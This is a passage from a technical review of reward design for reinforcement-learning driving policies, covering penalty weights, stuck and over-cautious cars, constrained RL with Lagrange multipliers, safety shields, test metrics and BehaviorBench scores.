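A high weight can't deter a manoeuvre that the reward doesn't penalise. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line at a red light spans only the lane that enters the intersection. In the remaining 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers reviewed, the car avoided the penalty by going round the line through the oncoming lane. Driving against the lane direction is also penalised, but by at most 0.025 points per tenth of a second if the simulator compares the car's heading with the oncoming lane. In that case, a detour of less than four seconds would lose the car less than the 1 point for crossing the line. Raising the red-light weight would make the detour even more favourable than crossing the line. The researchers suggest penalising the car for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane it uses.

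Stop signs had no penalty, so no setting of the existing weights could have taught the car to stop at them. The researchers left the penalty out because the map combines stop signs with yield signs, and they didn't want the car to stop without a reason. Of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, 62% involved no vehicle the car had to deal with, but 14% created a danger.

Other failures depended on the other driver. Sometimes the car pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching, and both braked in time but then stayed where they were. This aggressive manoeuvre ended in the kind of standstill that the two-car game predicts for a high collision penalty. In training, the oncoming car was another copy of the policy and could back out, but CARLA's vehicle did nothing to resolve the situation. The researchers concluded that their policies relied too heavily on others cooperating.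 In all, the cars got stuck in 17% of scenarios, either in a stand-off or partway through a tight turn.

Setting every weight to its maximum also leaves the balance between the penalties unchanged. In the Tartu tests, the collision weight was 100 times the discomfort weight, the same as for a driver with average weights. The penalties grew only relative to the waypoint reward. For Gigaflow's safety test, the researchers left the discomfort weight in the middle of its range, so the collision weight was 60 times the discomfort weight, compared with 30 times for an average driver.

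Finally, training rarely samples settings with every weight near its maximum. Under the published distributions, about one Tartu vehicle in 3.3 million would draw all six penalty and lane weights from the top tenth of their ranges. If the Transformer's 57 years are the sum of every vehicle's driving time, they contain about 60 million drives, of which only about 18 would come that close to the test setting. Gigaflow's safety test set five weights to their maximum, and the same calculation gives at least 8,000 training drives with all five in the top tenth. The Tartu network may still have extrapolated well from more moderate drivers, and nobody has tested whether its cars would drive better with less extreme weights. Designers could avoid relying on extrapolation by training on a wider range of weights than they plan to use.

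### A careful driver that gets stuck

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended the method to cars that drive from camera images. Learning from images by trial and error is slow, so they first trained a teacher network that receives exact positions, with 12 settings drawn at random for each vehicle. They then trained a second network on simulated images to plan the same path as the teacher, given the same settings. Finally, they adapted the second network's image processing to real photographs. *Pictura* (2026) also trains camera-based driving with weights redrawn for every vehicle in every episode.

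For testing, Rowe and colleagues chose one "careful-driver" setting, with the collision and off-road weights at 3 and the red-light weight at 1. The speeding weight was 0, although training had covered values from 0 to 1, so the name "careful-driver" is a poor guide to what the setting penalises.

They compared this careful policy with a network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers. On a benchmark built from real road scenes, the careful policy had the higher average score, 38.5 against 35.7. But in the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles behaved most aggressively, it scored 21.6 against 32.5. The researchers saw it yield to these vehicles and often get stuck, while the imitation policy drove fast enough to escape them. When the careful policy collided, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy.

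The researchers attribute the imitating car's advantage to a less safe driving style. That is plausible, but getting stuck is also a failure, and the weights that worked in ordinary traffic were too cautious here. The researchers could have tried a less cautious setting in the hardest scenarios without any new training.

### When the other drivers' weights change

The merging study *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* looked for a starting policy that a little extra training can adapt to any set of weights, rather than giving the network the weights as an input. In each round, the researchers drew 16 sets of speed weights for the eight surrounding vehicles, took one training step for each set, and adjusted the starting policy to improve the results after that step.

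The merging car's behaviour changed with its neighbours' reward weights. When two of the four vehicles behind it had high weights on speed, it let those two pass and merged into the next gap. When three or all four had high weights on speed, it waited for all of them to pass. An observer could have called the merging car overly cautious when it waited for four vehicles, although its own reward weights were the same each time.

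From this starting policy, about ten training steps were enough to match a policy trained fully for the new weights. The researchers then ran 5,000 merges across 50 random sets of weights. The adapted policy had no collisions, while a policy first trained in the ordinary way on a different set of weights and then adapted had six, too few for a firm estimate of the difference. The first policy was slightly faster, at 12.2 m/s against 11.5, but less smooth, with average jerk of 0.64 m/s³ against 0.12. The method needs practice merges with the new drivers before it can adapt, but a car on a real ramp meets those drivers only once.

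### Who should choose the style

In all these systems the researchers chose the weight setting themselves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the car drives like an ideal recorded driver. This could work for comfort and lane position but not for the collision weight, a limitation shared by other methods that learn from recorded traffic. It could also make the car easier for people to predict, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with humans.

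A passenger could reasonably choose how gently the car brakes, but a passenger who lowers the collision weight to save time also puts people in other cars at risk. The manufacturer should therefore fix the weights for collisions, red lights and leaving the road. It should choose them based on measured results, since the highest available values did not work well in Tartu.

Even a well-chosen setting may be wrong at particular moments. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a well-trained self-play policy fails mostly by running out of time, because it keeps yielding or stays in a deadlock. After such a failure, their software returns to an earlier moment and lets the same network try again with five settings, from cautious to aggressive. It accepts a retry only if the car completes its task without causing another vehicle to collide or leave the road, or to do so earlier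 than it otherwise would have. The network then learns to drive as it did in the accepted retry when it is in that situation under its normal setting.

This extra training took 1% as many steps as the original and resolved a substantial share of the timeouts. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the car a more aggressive setting throughout, but this did not achieve the same balance between finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

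## Taking collision avoidance out of the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a collision only reduces the total reward, so a big enough gain in speed or progress can outweigh it. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that adjusting the penalty cannot solve this, because a penalty large enough to prevent accidents makes the returns too noisy to learn from, and reducing it enough to allow learning permits too many accidents. The paper instead assigns collision avoidance to a separate planner. Other researchers set a limit on collisions during training or block dangerous actions before the car carries them out.

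### The noise from a rare, heavy penalty

Suppose a drive has probability p of ending in an accident, which gives a return of −r. All other drives have returns between −1, for a failed overtaking attempt, and 1, for a smooth one. Accidents lower the average return by p × r. If p × r is tiny, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can have the higher average. The penalty r must therefore be much larger than 1/p to hold the accident probability to p, as the break-even formula roughly implies.

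The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first part, and the average return can be no farther from zero than pr + (1 − p). So

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and r is well above 1/p, the right-hand side is roughly pr².

If the accident probability is one in a million and the penalty is ten million, pr² is 100 million. Subtracting about 121 gives the variance, so the standard deviation is about 10,000 points. Without accidents, returns between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1. Measuring the average return to within about 0.1 points would therefore take up to 100 drives if accidents never happened, but about 10 billion when they can.

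Training uses drives in batches, and a batch of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no accident, in which case the penalty has no effect on what the car learns. In the other 1% of batches, a single accident usually shifts the average by 1,000 points and hides everything the car could learn from the batch about overtaking. Subtracting a baseline is the standard remedy for noisy returns, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that estimating the baseline then becomes just as hard.

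The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that taking risks makes a car more likely to succeed and that only the accident itself is penalized. If a car can avoid danger by waiting a few seconds, it can learn to wait without a penalty of millions, and Gigaflow's careful cars rarely crashed with a penalty of only a few points. Penalties for short times to collision also provide feedback on drives without a crash. The argument shows that a crash penalty can't guarantee a very low accident rate, not that a weighted sum can't produce one.

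### Learned desires and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the policy into a learned part and a planner that involves no learning. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the road in steps of half a lane, and a label for each nearby vehicle that marks whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner then looks for the path that best fits these choices.

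The planner still minimises a weighted sum, with costs for missing the target speed, the position and each label. For example, if the car should give way and would reach the point where the two paths cross at time t, while the other vehicle gets there at time t′, the cost is

max(0, t′ − t + 0.5)

This term is zero if the car arrives at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same moment, rather than giving collisions a weight in the sum.

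The learned part can still drive assertively. The researchers tried the system on a double merge, where vehicles arrive from both sides and many need to cross to the other side within about 100 m. If a lane change isn't possible yet, the policy can "push" by driving on the line between the lanes. The policy's reward covers success, smoothness and the comfort of other drivers. The researchers call the result a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software, and they give no collision rates.

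The path in their example lasts only one second. At 16 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 3.2 seconds and 26 m to stop. A path can therefore be clear for its whole length and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash afterwards. A safety rule has to ensure that every action it permits leaves another permitted action at the next step. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) addresses this problem for several vehicles, with a filter meant to keep their joint state safe at every step.

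### A limit on collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the learned policy in one piece and changes the goal:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return of policy π without a collision term, J_C is its expected number of collisions per drive, and d is the limit. The most common method combines the two with a multiplier λ:

L = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ itself:

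new λ = max(0, λ + β · (J_C − d))

where β sets the size of the adjustment. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

Suppose the limit is 0.3% of drives, λ is 100, β is 2,000 and the current policy collides in 0.8% of drives. The new multiplier is 100 + 2,000 × (0.008 − 0.003) = 110. If the next policy collides in 0.2% of drives, λ falls to 108.

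The product λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J_R − λJ_C. This is the old weighted sum with λ as the collision penalty, so the method tunes the collision weight automatically. With 10 points for the exit and 1 for a lane change, raising λ from 100 to 110 lowers the break-even crash risk from 8.2% to 7.5%. The method has an advantage over tuning by hand because the designer states the limit in collisions per drive. If someone later doubles the speed weight, λ can rise to compensate.

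The multiplier doesn't solve the problem of rare accidents, though. With a limit of one accident per million drives and batches of 10,000 drives, about 99 batches in 100 contain no accident, and each of these lowers λ slightly. The other batch contains one accident and raises λ by 99 times as much. If taking more risk does raise the success rate, λ also has to grow into the millions, and the variance grows with it. Researchers therefore often limit something more frequent than accidents, such as driving too close to other cars.

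The multiplier may also never settle. With the three policies from the Pareto example and a limit of seven collisions per 1,000 trips, the aggressive policy exceeds the limit, so λ rises past 2.5, where the cautious policy becomes the best, and then falls again. Training swings between these two policies and never selects the middle one, even though it is the fastest within the limit. A neural network changes gradually, so its swings may be milder, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) lists oscillation and broken limits among the known weaknesses of multiplier methods.

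Discounting can also loosen the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 100 steps into a drive counts as 0.37 of a collision. A limit of 0.003 on the discounted total would allow collisions in 0.8% of drives if they all happened at step 100.

### Constrained policies in simulated traffic

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) combines a collision limit with a fixed order of decisions. In the merging task, a leader on the main road chooses first, taking the follower's likely response into account. The follower, on a side road that ends at an obstacle, sees the leader's choice before making its own. The software checks every pair of actions and discards those whose expected collision cost exceeds the limit. For tasks with continuous steering or throttle, where it can't list every action, it uses multipliers.

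The first car across the finish line earned 10 points and the second earned 5, so each had a reason to hurry. Once training settled, the constrained cars no longer collided in the merge, while a leader-follower method without the limit still had collisions about 10% of the time. The fixed order probably also helped prevent collisions, because it determines who goes first, as the priority rule did in the two-car game. The test involved only two vehicles, however, and the limit left one of them at a disadvantage. Leaders typically earned more than followers, and at a roundabout the leader often sped up to take the shorter inner lane, forcing the follower into the outer one.

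*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the conflict between driving reward and safety during training. The researchers calculate a separate gradient for each goal, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that improves that goal fastest. If the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a step along either one makes the other goal worse.

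Suppose a network has only two parameters, with a reward gradient of (2, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). The benefit of a small step to each goal is roughly the inner product of the step and that goal's gradient. Adding the two gradients gives the step (1, 1), which has a benefit of 2 for reward and 0 for safety. The new method searches near this sum for the step whose smaller benefit is as large as possible:

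maximise the smaller of (reward gradient · h) and (safety gradient · h), with |h − sum| ≤ 0.9 × |sum|

The answer is about (0.75, 2.25), with a benefit of 1.5 for each goal.

This balances each training step, but the result still depends on weights, which set the length of the safety gradient. The researchers fixed the multiplier at 1 and gave the safety terms separate weights, including 5 for following distance and 1 for space at the side, plus 100 points for a collision. Their formal limit on the total safety cost is zero, but the following-distance cost is above zero whenever a car is less than 50 m ahead in the same lane, so no policy could meet that limit in ordinary traffic. In effect, the method still trades safety cost against reward.

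The trained car drove 600 km in 50 new scenarios without a collision. This is encouraging, but the distance is short. A car that averaged one crash every 200 km would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Only one vehicle was learning, and Zhang, Zhan and colleagues left aggressive drivers and near-collisions to future work.

Hazra and colleagues tackled a different cause of unstable training. Some methods apply a penalty only after the policy breaks the limit, so the incentive changes abruptly at the boundary. Their penalty also rewards a policy for staying below the limit. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is proportional to

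x, when x is zero or more

α · (exp(x/α) − 1), when x is below zero

With α = 0.5, a policy one unit below the limit gets a bonus of 0.43, and a policy ten units below gets 0.5, so extra caution soon adds almost nothing. The researchers chose this shape because a bonus that kept growing could produce a policy so cautious that it never reached its goal. They acknowledge that even the capped bonus can reduce the return, since it keeps pushing the policy towards safety after the limit has been met.

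The value of α therefore also controls caution. In tests with simulated running robots, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. For driving, Hazra and colleagues trained ten vehicles at an intersection and in a parking lot, and these earned about as much total reward as vehicles trained with two existing methods. They report no collision rates for the vehicles, so the results show that the method can train several cars together but not that it makes them safer.

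### Blocking actions before the car takes them

An action mask removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses. A shield lets the policy choose and then replaces or corrects a dangerous choice. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a shield, called a safety layer, that makes the smallest correction it can:

minimise (a − a_policy)² subject to g · a + c ≤ d

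Here a_policy is the action the policy outputs, c is the present safety cost, g is the estimated increase in cost per unit of action, and d is the limit. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², and c = 0.05, g = 0.1 and d = 0.1. The car then accelerates at 0.5 m/s², the largest value permitted. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of g, which is learned in this design.

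Zhang (2024) built an action mask for three CAVs, one on the merging lane and one in each of two main lanes, in the Delft master's thesis *Cooperative Planning and Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles' On-ramp Merging*. Before the policy chooses an action, the software simulates the candidates for one second. It removes acceleration if the time to collision with the car in front would fall to 2 seconds or less, and applies a similar rule to braking when a car is close behind. It also removes any lane change that ends in a simulated collision.

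At the first test, when the policy had hardly learned anything, an average of 0.37 CAVs per episode crashed with the mask on and 1.27 with it off. Over 150 tests during training, the averages were 0.12 with the mask and 0.26 without it. The mask helped most at the start of training, but it didn't prevent every collision.

Zhang then combined the mask with a better way of estimating returns. In the final tests, the cars had no collisions in 40 episodes at each of three traffic densities. Under the original algorithm, between 0.10 and 0.20 CAVs per episode collided. The cars were also 8% to 11% faster, so blocking actions need not slow traffic down. With only 120 episodes, though, the result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2.5% of episodes. The thesis also kept collisions in the reward, at a weight of 1,000, so the mask supplemented the weighted sum.

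The mask assumes that other CAVs will act dangerously, for example that the one in front will brake suddenly. It predicts human-driven vehicles with the same car-following model that controls their speed in the simulator, which makes prediction unusually easy, because no such exact model is available for real drivers. The thesis points out that the mask also misses some threats. When a car wants to move left, the mask doesn't check for vehicles in its current lane that might move left at the same time. The simulated cars could also accelerate or brake at up to 10 m/s², which the thesis calls unrealistic, so an escape that depends on such braking might fail on a real road.

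Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, compared risk penalties with an external shield for a CAV learning to leave a lane of mixed traffic and join the back of a platoon in a reserved lane. With the penalties in the weighted sum, the best of three algorithms joined successfully about 98% of the time and collided less than 1% of the time, though it needed more decision steps. The shield, which was based on time to collision, prevented collisions effectively, but its interventions could make joining less efficient.

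### Choosing the limit

With these methods, the designer still has to trade off aggression against caution by deciding how much risk is acceptable, even if that decision no longer appears as a collision weight.

Even with a limit of zero collisions, someone may still have to choose a collision weight. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a zero limit in one of its tasks, with a separate multiplier for each agent. Since the number of collisions can't go below zero, these multipliers can rise but never fall, so the software caps them. After enough collisions, a multiplier stays at the cap, which then acts as an ordinary hand-chosen collision weight. The researchers vary the cap to trace the trade-off between safety and the agents' task.

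An average limit also permits very uneven behaviour. Suppose a car drives perfectly on 99% of its trips and takes a 30% crash risk on the rest, perhaps whenever it is about to miss an exit. It collides on 0.3% of trips overall, which meets the limit from the earlier example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) warns that limits on expected cost can still allow violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) warns that they can allow individual dangerous actions, and adds that overly conservative filters can restrict what the policy explores.

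One response is to let the multiplier depend on the situation. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), it is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety and infinite where no safe course remains. The software treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. Varying the multiplier catches the car that is reckless only near exits, but a network has to learn the value for each situation and can get it wrong in situations that training seldom covered.

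### Margins that bring caution back

A rule that applies at every step needs a definition of a safe gap. Yan and colleagues use the distance at which a car can still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as possible, with an allowance for reaction time. For two cars at the same speed v, a simplified version is

safe gap = v × reaction time + v²/(2 × rear car's braking) − v²/(2 × front car's braking)

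A car changing lanes needs such a gap both ahead and behind. The table applies the formula at 25 m/s, for a car 5 m long and randomly spaced traffic with an average gap of 60 m.

| Assumptions | Safe gap on each side | Total space needed | Gaps large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s reaction, equal braking | 12.5 m | 30 m | 61% |
| 1 s reaction, equal braking | 25 m | 55 m | 40% |
| 1 s reaction, rear car brakes at 6 m/s², front car at 8 m/s² | 38 m | 81 m | 26% |
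| 1 s reaction, rear car brakes at 6 m/s², front car stops instantly | 77 m | 159 m | 7% |

The car can use three gaps in five under the first set of assumptions but only one in 14 under the last, where it may well miss its exit even though the reward is unchanged. It would look overly cautious, but lowering the collision weight would change nothing because the filter would still reject the gap. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* likewise requires a minimum clearance from lane edges and another from vehicles.

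Sometimes the car can't satisfy all its rules at once. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that learns by imitating another controller. One rule limited its acceleration and another required it to brake for pedestrians. With only the acceleration rule, the car couldn't brake hard enough and hit pedestrians in 31% of tests. It hit them in 14% when the two rules had equal priority, and in none when the pedestrian rule came first. A lane-changing car can face a similar conflict if a vehicle cuts in ahead while another follows closely behind, so its designer has to rank the rules in advance.

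The constraints can also improve the reward. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, build a reward for several CAVs at a multi-lane intersection from the quantities that a safety filter would check. It outperformed two hand-made rewards and was less sensitive to its settings. This design puts collision avoidance back into the reward, but bases it on how well the vehicles' joint actions satisfy the safety constraints, so the cars can learn even from drives without a crash.

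## Testing whether a policy is too aggressive or too cautious

Returns calculated with different reward weights can't be compared. Suppose a policy gets 90% of cars to their exits and collides in 1% of drives. If reaching an exit adds 10 points and a collision subtracts 100, the average return is 9 − 1 = 8. If a collision subtracts 500, the same driving has an average return of 9 − 5 = 4.

Even under one fixed reward, a safe policy and one that sometimes crashes can have the same average return. If reaching the exit earns 10 points and a collision loses 100, a policy that reaches 95% of exits and collides in 0.5% of drives averages 9 points, the same as a policy that reaches 90% of exits and never collides. A low return also doesn't necessarily mean that vehicles miss their exits. The rule-based vehicles in Dong and colleagues' study had a large negative reward, yet all of them left at their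 exits.

*Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Diverse Behavioral Traffic* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a car to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights. The car earned 2 points for getting through, lost 2 for a collision and earned up to 0.04 points per tenth of a second for speed. As with Dong and colleagues' speed reward, without discounting, the speed points add up to the same amount over a fixed distance at any steady speed within the limit. A slow car and a fast one could therefore finish with the same total reward. The paper also reports collisions, average speed and travel time separately, which would distinguish the two cars.

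### What to measure

The table lists eight measures for lane changing. A vehicle passage is one trip by one trained vehicle through the test road.

| Measure | Formula | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Collisions ÷ vehicle passages, or ÷ kilometres driven | Aggression or poor control |
| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed, reported as the share of time below 3 s | Near misses |
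| Braking forced on others | Lane changes after which the car behind brakes harder than 4.5 m/s² ÷ all lane changes | Cutting in, even when nobody crashes |
| Exits reached | Vehicles leaving at their exit ÷ vehicles that needed it | Failure at the task, often from excess caution |
| Waiting time | Seconds below 1 m/s with a clear road ahead, per passage | Hesitation and stand-offs |
| Usable gaps refused | Safe gaps refused ÷ safe gaps available while the car needs to change lanes | Excess caution, as distinct from heavy traffic |
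| Lane changes | Lane changes ÷ kilometres driven | Weaving if high, reluctance if low |
| Speed of all traffic | Total distance of all vehicles ÷ their total time on the road | Delay that the trained cars impose on others |

The thresholds are conventions. Gao and colleagues used 4.5 m/s² for hard braking, and Klimke and colleagues used 1 m/s for a stopped vehicle. Distelzweig and colleagues counted moments with less than 3 seconds to collision to find difficult traffic scenes.

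Time to collision has a blind spot. A car at 14 m/s that is 20 m behind another at 10 m/s has 5 seconds. If both drive at 14 m/s, the time is infinite, even with a gap of 2 m, so a tester also needs to record following distances. The simple formula also ignores vehicles in other lanes. Liu and colleagues used a two-dimensional version as an input to their policy:

time to collision = distance² / (closing velocity · relative position)

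Suppose a car is approaching a vehicle at 4 m/s, and that vehicle is 12 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, in the next lane. The formula gives 156/48, or about 3.3 seconds, although the two would pass without touching if both kept their lanes. A test that used this formula would count some ordinary overtaking as near misses.

Counting refused gaps takes more work than the other measures, because the software has to record gaps that the car never tried to enter. It also needs a rule for which gaps are safe, such as the 62 m calculated earlier for a car at 14 m/s.

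### Telling the three problems apart

In this invented example, three trained policies and a scripted driver each make 10,000 passages along a 500 m road. The scripted driver, like the one in the tuning example, takes the first safe gap. The three policies trained with the same 10-point reward for reaching the exit but with different penalties.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Scripted driver |
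|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1,000 passages | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Time with less than 3 s to collision | 6% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Lane changes that force hard braking | 14% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Exits reached | 99% | 81% | 80% | 95% |
| Waiting time per passage | 1 s | 12 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Usable gaps refused | 2% | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Lane changes per km | 5 | 2.4 | 7 | 3 |
| Speed of all traffic | 12.5 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s | 11.8 m/s |
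| Penalties for a lane change and a collision | 0 and 20 | 5 and 100 | 1 and 100 | – |
| Average return under those penalties | 9.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 | – |
| Scripted driver's return under the same penalties | 9.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 | – |

Policy A is aggressive. It reaches almost every exit and traffic moves fastest around it, but it collides more than four times as often as the scripted driver and often makes the car behind brake hard. Policy B is overly cautious. It has the fewest collisions, but it refuses more than half of the gaps it could safely use and misses 19% of its exits. Each policy earns more reward than the scripted driver under the penalties it was trained with, so training seems to have worked and the designer should look at the reward.

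Policy C has nearly as many collisions as A and misses about as many exits as B. Someone who watched a few clips might call it either aggressive or timid. The scripted driver does better on every measure and would get a higher reward under any sensible weights, so the first thing to fix is the training or the information the car receives.

Comparing the returns alone would be misleading. B's return is lower than C's only because B's lane-change penalty is five times as large. Under B's penalties, C's return would average −10.3.

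A fourth pattern can resemble C. A car might reject safe gaps for the first 400 m and then force its way in during the last 100 m, so its averages show both faults. Splitting each measure by distance to the exit reveals the change in behavior. The cause could be a reward that gives too little incentive to change lanes early.

### How many drives a crash rate needs

If a policy collides in a share p of passages and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing no collisions in n passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

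(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Gao and colleagues' most cautious mode had no collisions in what were probably 450 vehicle passages with the better of their two algorithms. Its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.67%, or one in 150 passages. The other three modes' rates with that algorithm were all about that high or lower, so the result doesn't clearly show that the cautious mode collides less often.

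Showing that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passages without a collision. If one collision occurs, it takes about 47,400 passages, and if two occur, about 63,000. With 15 CAVs per episode, 30,000 passages require 2,000 episodes. Gao and colleagues apparently ran 30 episodes for each mode.

Vehicles in one episode share the same traffic, so their results are not fully independent. In the worst case, the effective sample size is just the number of episodes. Thirty episodes without a collision would still be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 9.5% of episodes.

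A good policy can also fail such a test by bad luck. A policy with a true collision rate of one in 10,000 passages has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 passages without a collision. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 285,000.

Comparing two sets of weights also takes many passages. If one policy collides in 0.2% of passages and the other in 0.4%, a test needs about 12,000 passages per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing near misses takes fewer passages because they are more common, but the tester has to check that they rise and fall with actual crashes.

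Extra test drives can't make up for a lack of training runs. Suppose one run in ten produces a dangerous policy from the same reward weights. A researcher who trains once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and one who trains three times has a 73% chance. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous policy. Liu and colleagues trained with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, and specified 50 test episodes. They report no collisions for their method once training had settled. Even if 50 episodes for each seed, 150 in all, were free of collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 2%.

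Traffic density also matters. Hou and Graf's vehicles did better than simulated human drivers in congestion but worse on a clear road. A test with five training runs, three densities and 30,000 passages for each combination of run and density needs 450,000 passages, which is feasible in a fast simulator. PufferDrive, which Distelzweig and colleagues used, handled 1.7 million vehicle steps a second while training on eight graphics processors. At that rate, 450,000 passages of nine seconds each, with ten steps a second, would take about 24 seconds, counting only the cars under test.

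### Testing among different kinds of drivers

A policy may drive well only in the kind of traffic it trained with. Liu and colleagues put six human-driven vehicles at their intersection, two aggressive, two normal and two conservative. The aggressive drivers had a target speed of 20 m/s, kept a time gap of 1 second and ignored the right of way. The conservative ones had a target speed of 12 m/s, kept a 2-second gap and tended to let others through first. The learning car received each driver's type as an input, which a real car would have to infer. The researchers also report one set of results for the whole mixture, so the average could hide a weakness against one type.

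BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, tests the same planners separately against eight kinds of traffic. (A planner is any program that decides how the car under test drives, learned or not.) The score for each scene is

C × D × G × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

where C is 1 if the car causes no collision, D is 1 if it stays on the road and G is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0, so any of the three failures gives a score of zero. The other terms run from 0 to 1. Comfort falls with hard acceleration, braking or steering, and with sudden changes in acceleration. Lane alignment is the share of time in which the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction. Lane centring falls from 1 to 0 as the car's average distance from the middle of the lane grows to 2 m. A lane change costs a little centring while it lasts,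 but missing the goal costs the whole score, so the benchmark doesn't favour staying in lane at any price.

A hesitant car that stops in traffic and gets hit adds nothing to the at-fault rate, because a stationary car is never at fault in a collision with another vehicle. It still scores zero, because the collision ends the drive before the goal. A car is at fault if it runs into a stopped vehicle or one ahead that it is approaching, or if it touches a pedestrian or cyclist. If another vehicle hits it from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

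The main test has 1,000 interactive scenes from recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers ranked the recordings by features such as crossing paths, moments with less than 3 seconds to collision and the number of vehicles nearby. They halved the ranking score if the car could reach its goal without a lane change or turn. They used interactive scenes because older tests are too easy. A rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 out of 100 on Val14, a widely used older test. A second set has 1,000 scenes drawn at random.

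Three of the eight kinds of traffic come from a single policy trained with reward conditioning, and a fourth mixes the three. These are the main coefficients:

| Coefficient | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed at which reaching the goal counts | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Off-road weight | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Discomfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
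| Lane-alignment weight | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Lane-centring weight | 0.00025 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 |

The normal and cautious drivers have the same collision weight. The cautious ones are slow probably because they must arrive at 5 m/s or less and receive larger penalties for discomfort and for leaving the middle of the lane. The benchmark's "cautious" traffic therefore doesn't test the effect of a higher collision weight.

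The remaining four kinds are vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), copies of a self-play policy, vehicles driven by SMART (a network that imitates recorded drivers), and replays of the original recordings, where the other vehicles don't react to the car under test.

### How the planners scored

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners. Three of them, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), SMART and the self-play policy, also serve as traffic. The fourth, PDM, is the rule-based planner that did so well on Val14. It tries 15 versions of IDM and follows the best one, but it can't change lanes. The fifth is a hybrid of PDM and the self-play policy. The table shows average scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes.

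| Traffic | IDM | PDM | Self-play | SMART | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.0 | 46.7 | 27.7 | 48.5 |
| Self-play copies | 20.5 | 29.1 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 59.4 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 48.5 | 36.2 | 54.1 |
| Replayed recordings | 12.1 | 20.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| Aggressive | 19.6 | 34.0 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 64.0 |
| Normal | 19.2 | 29.6 | 54.1 | 33.2 | 61.1 |
| Cautious | 12.4 | 16.5 | 44.3 | 21.5 | 47.6 |
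| Mixture of the three styles | 16.4 | 24.6 | 51.5 | 29.5 | 56.7 |

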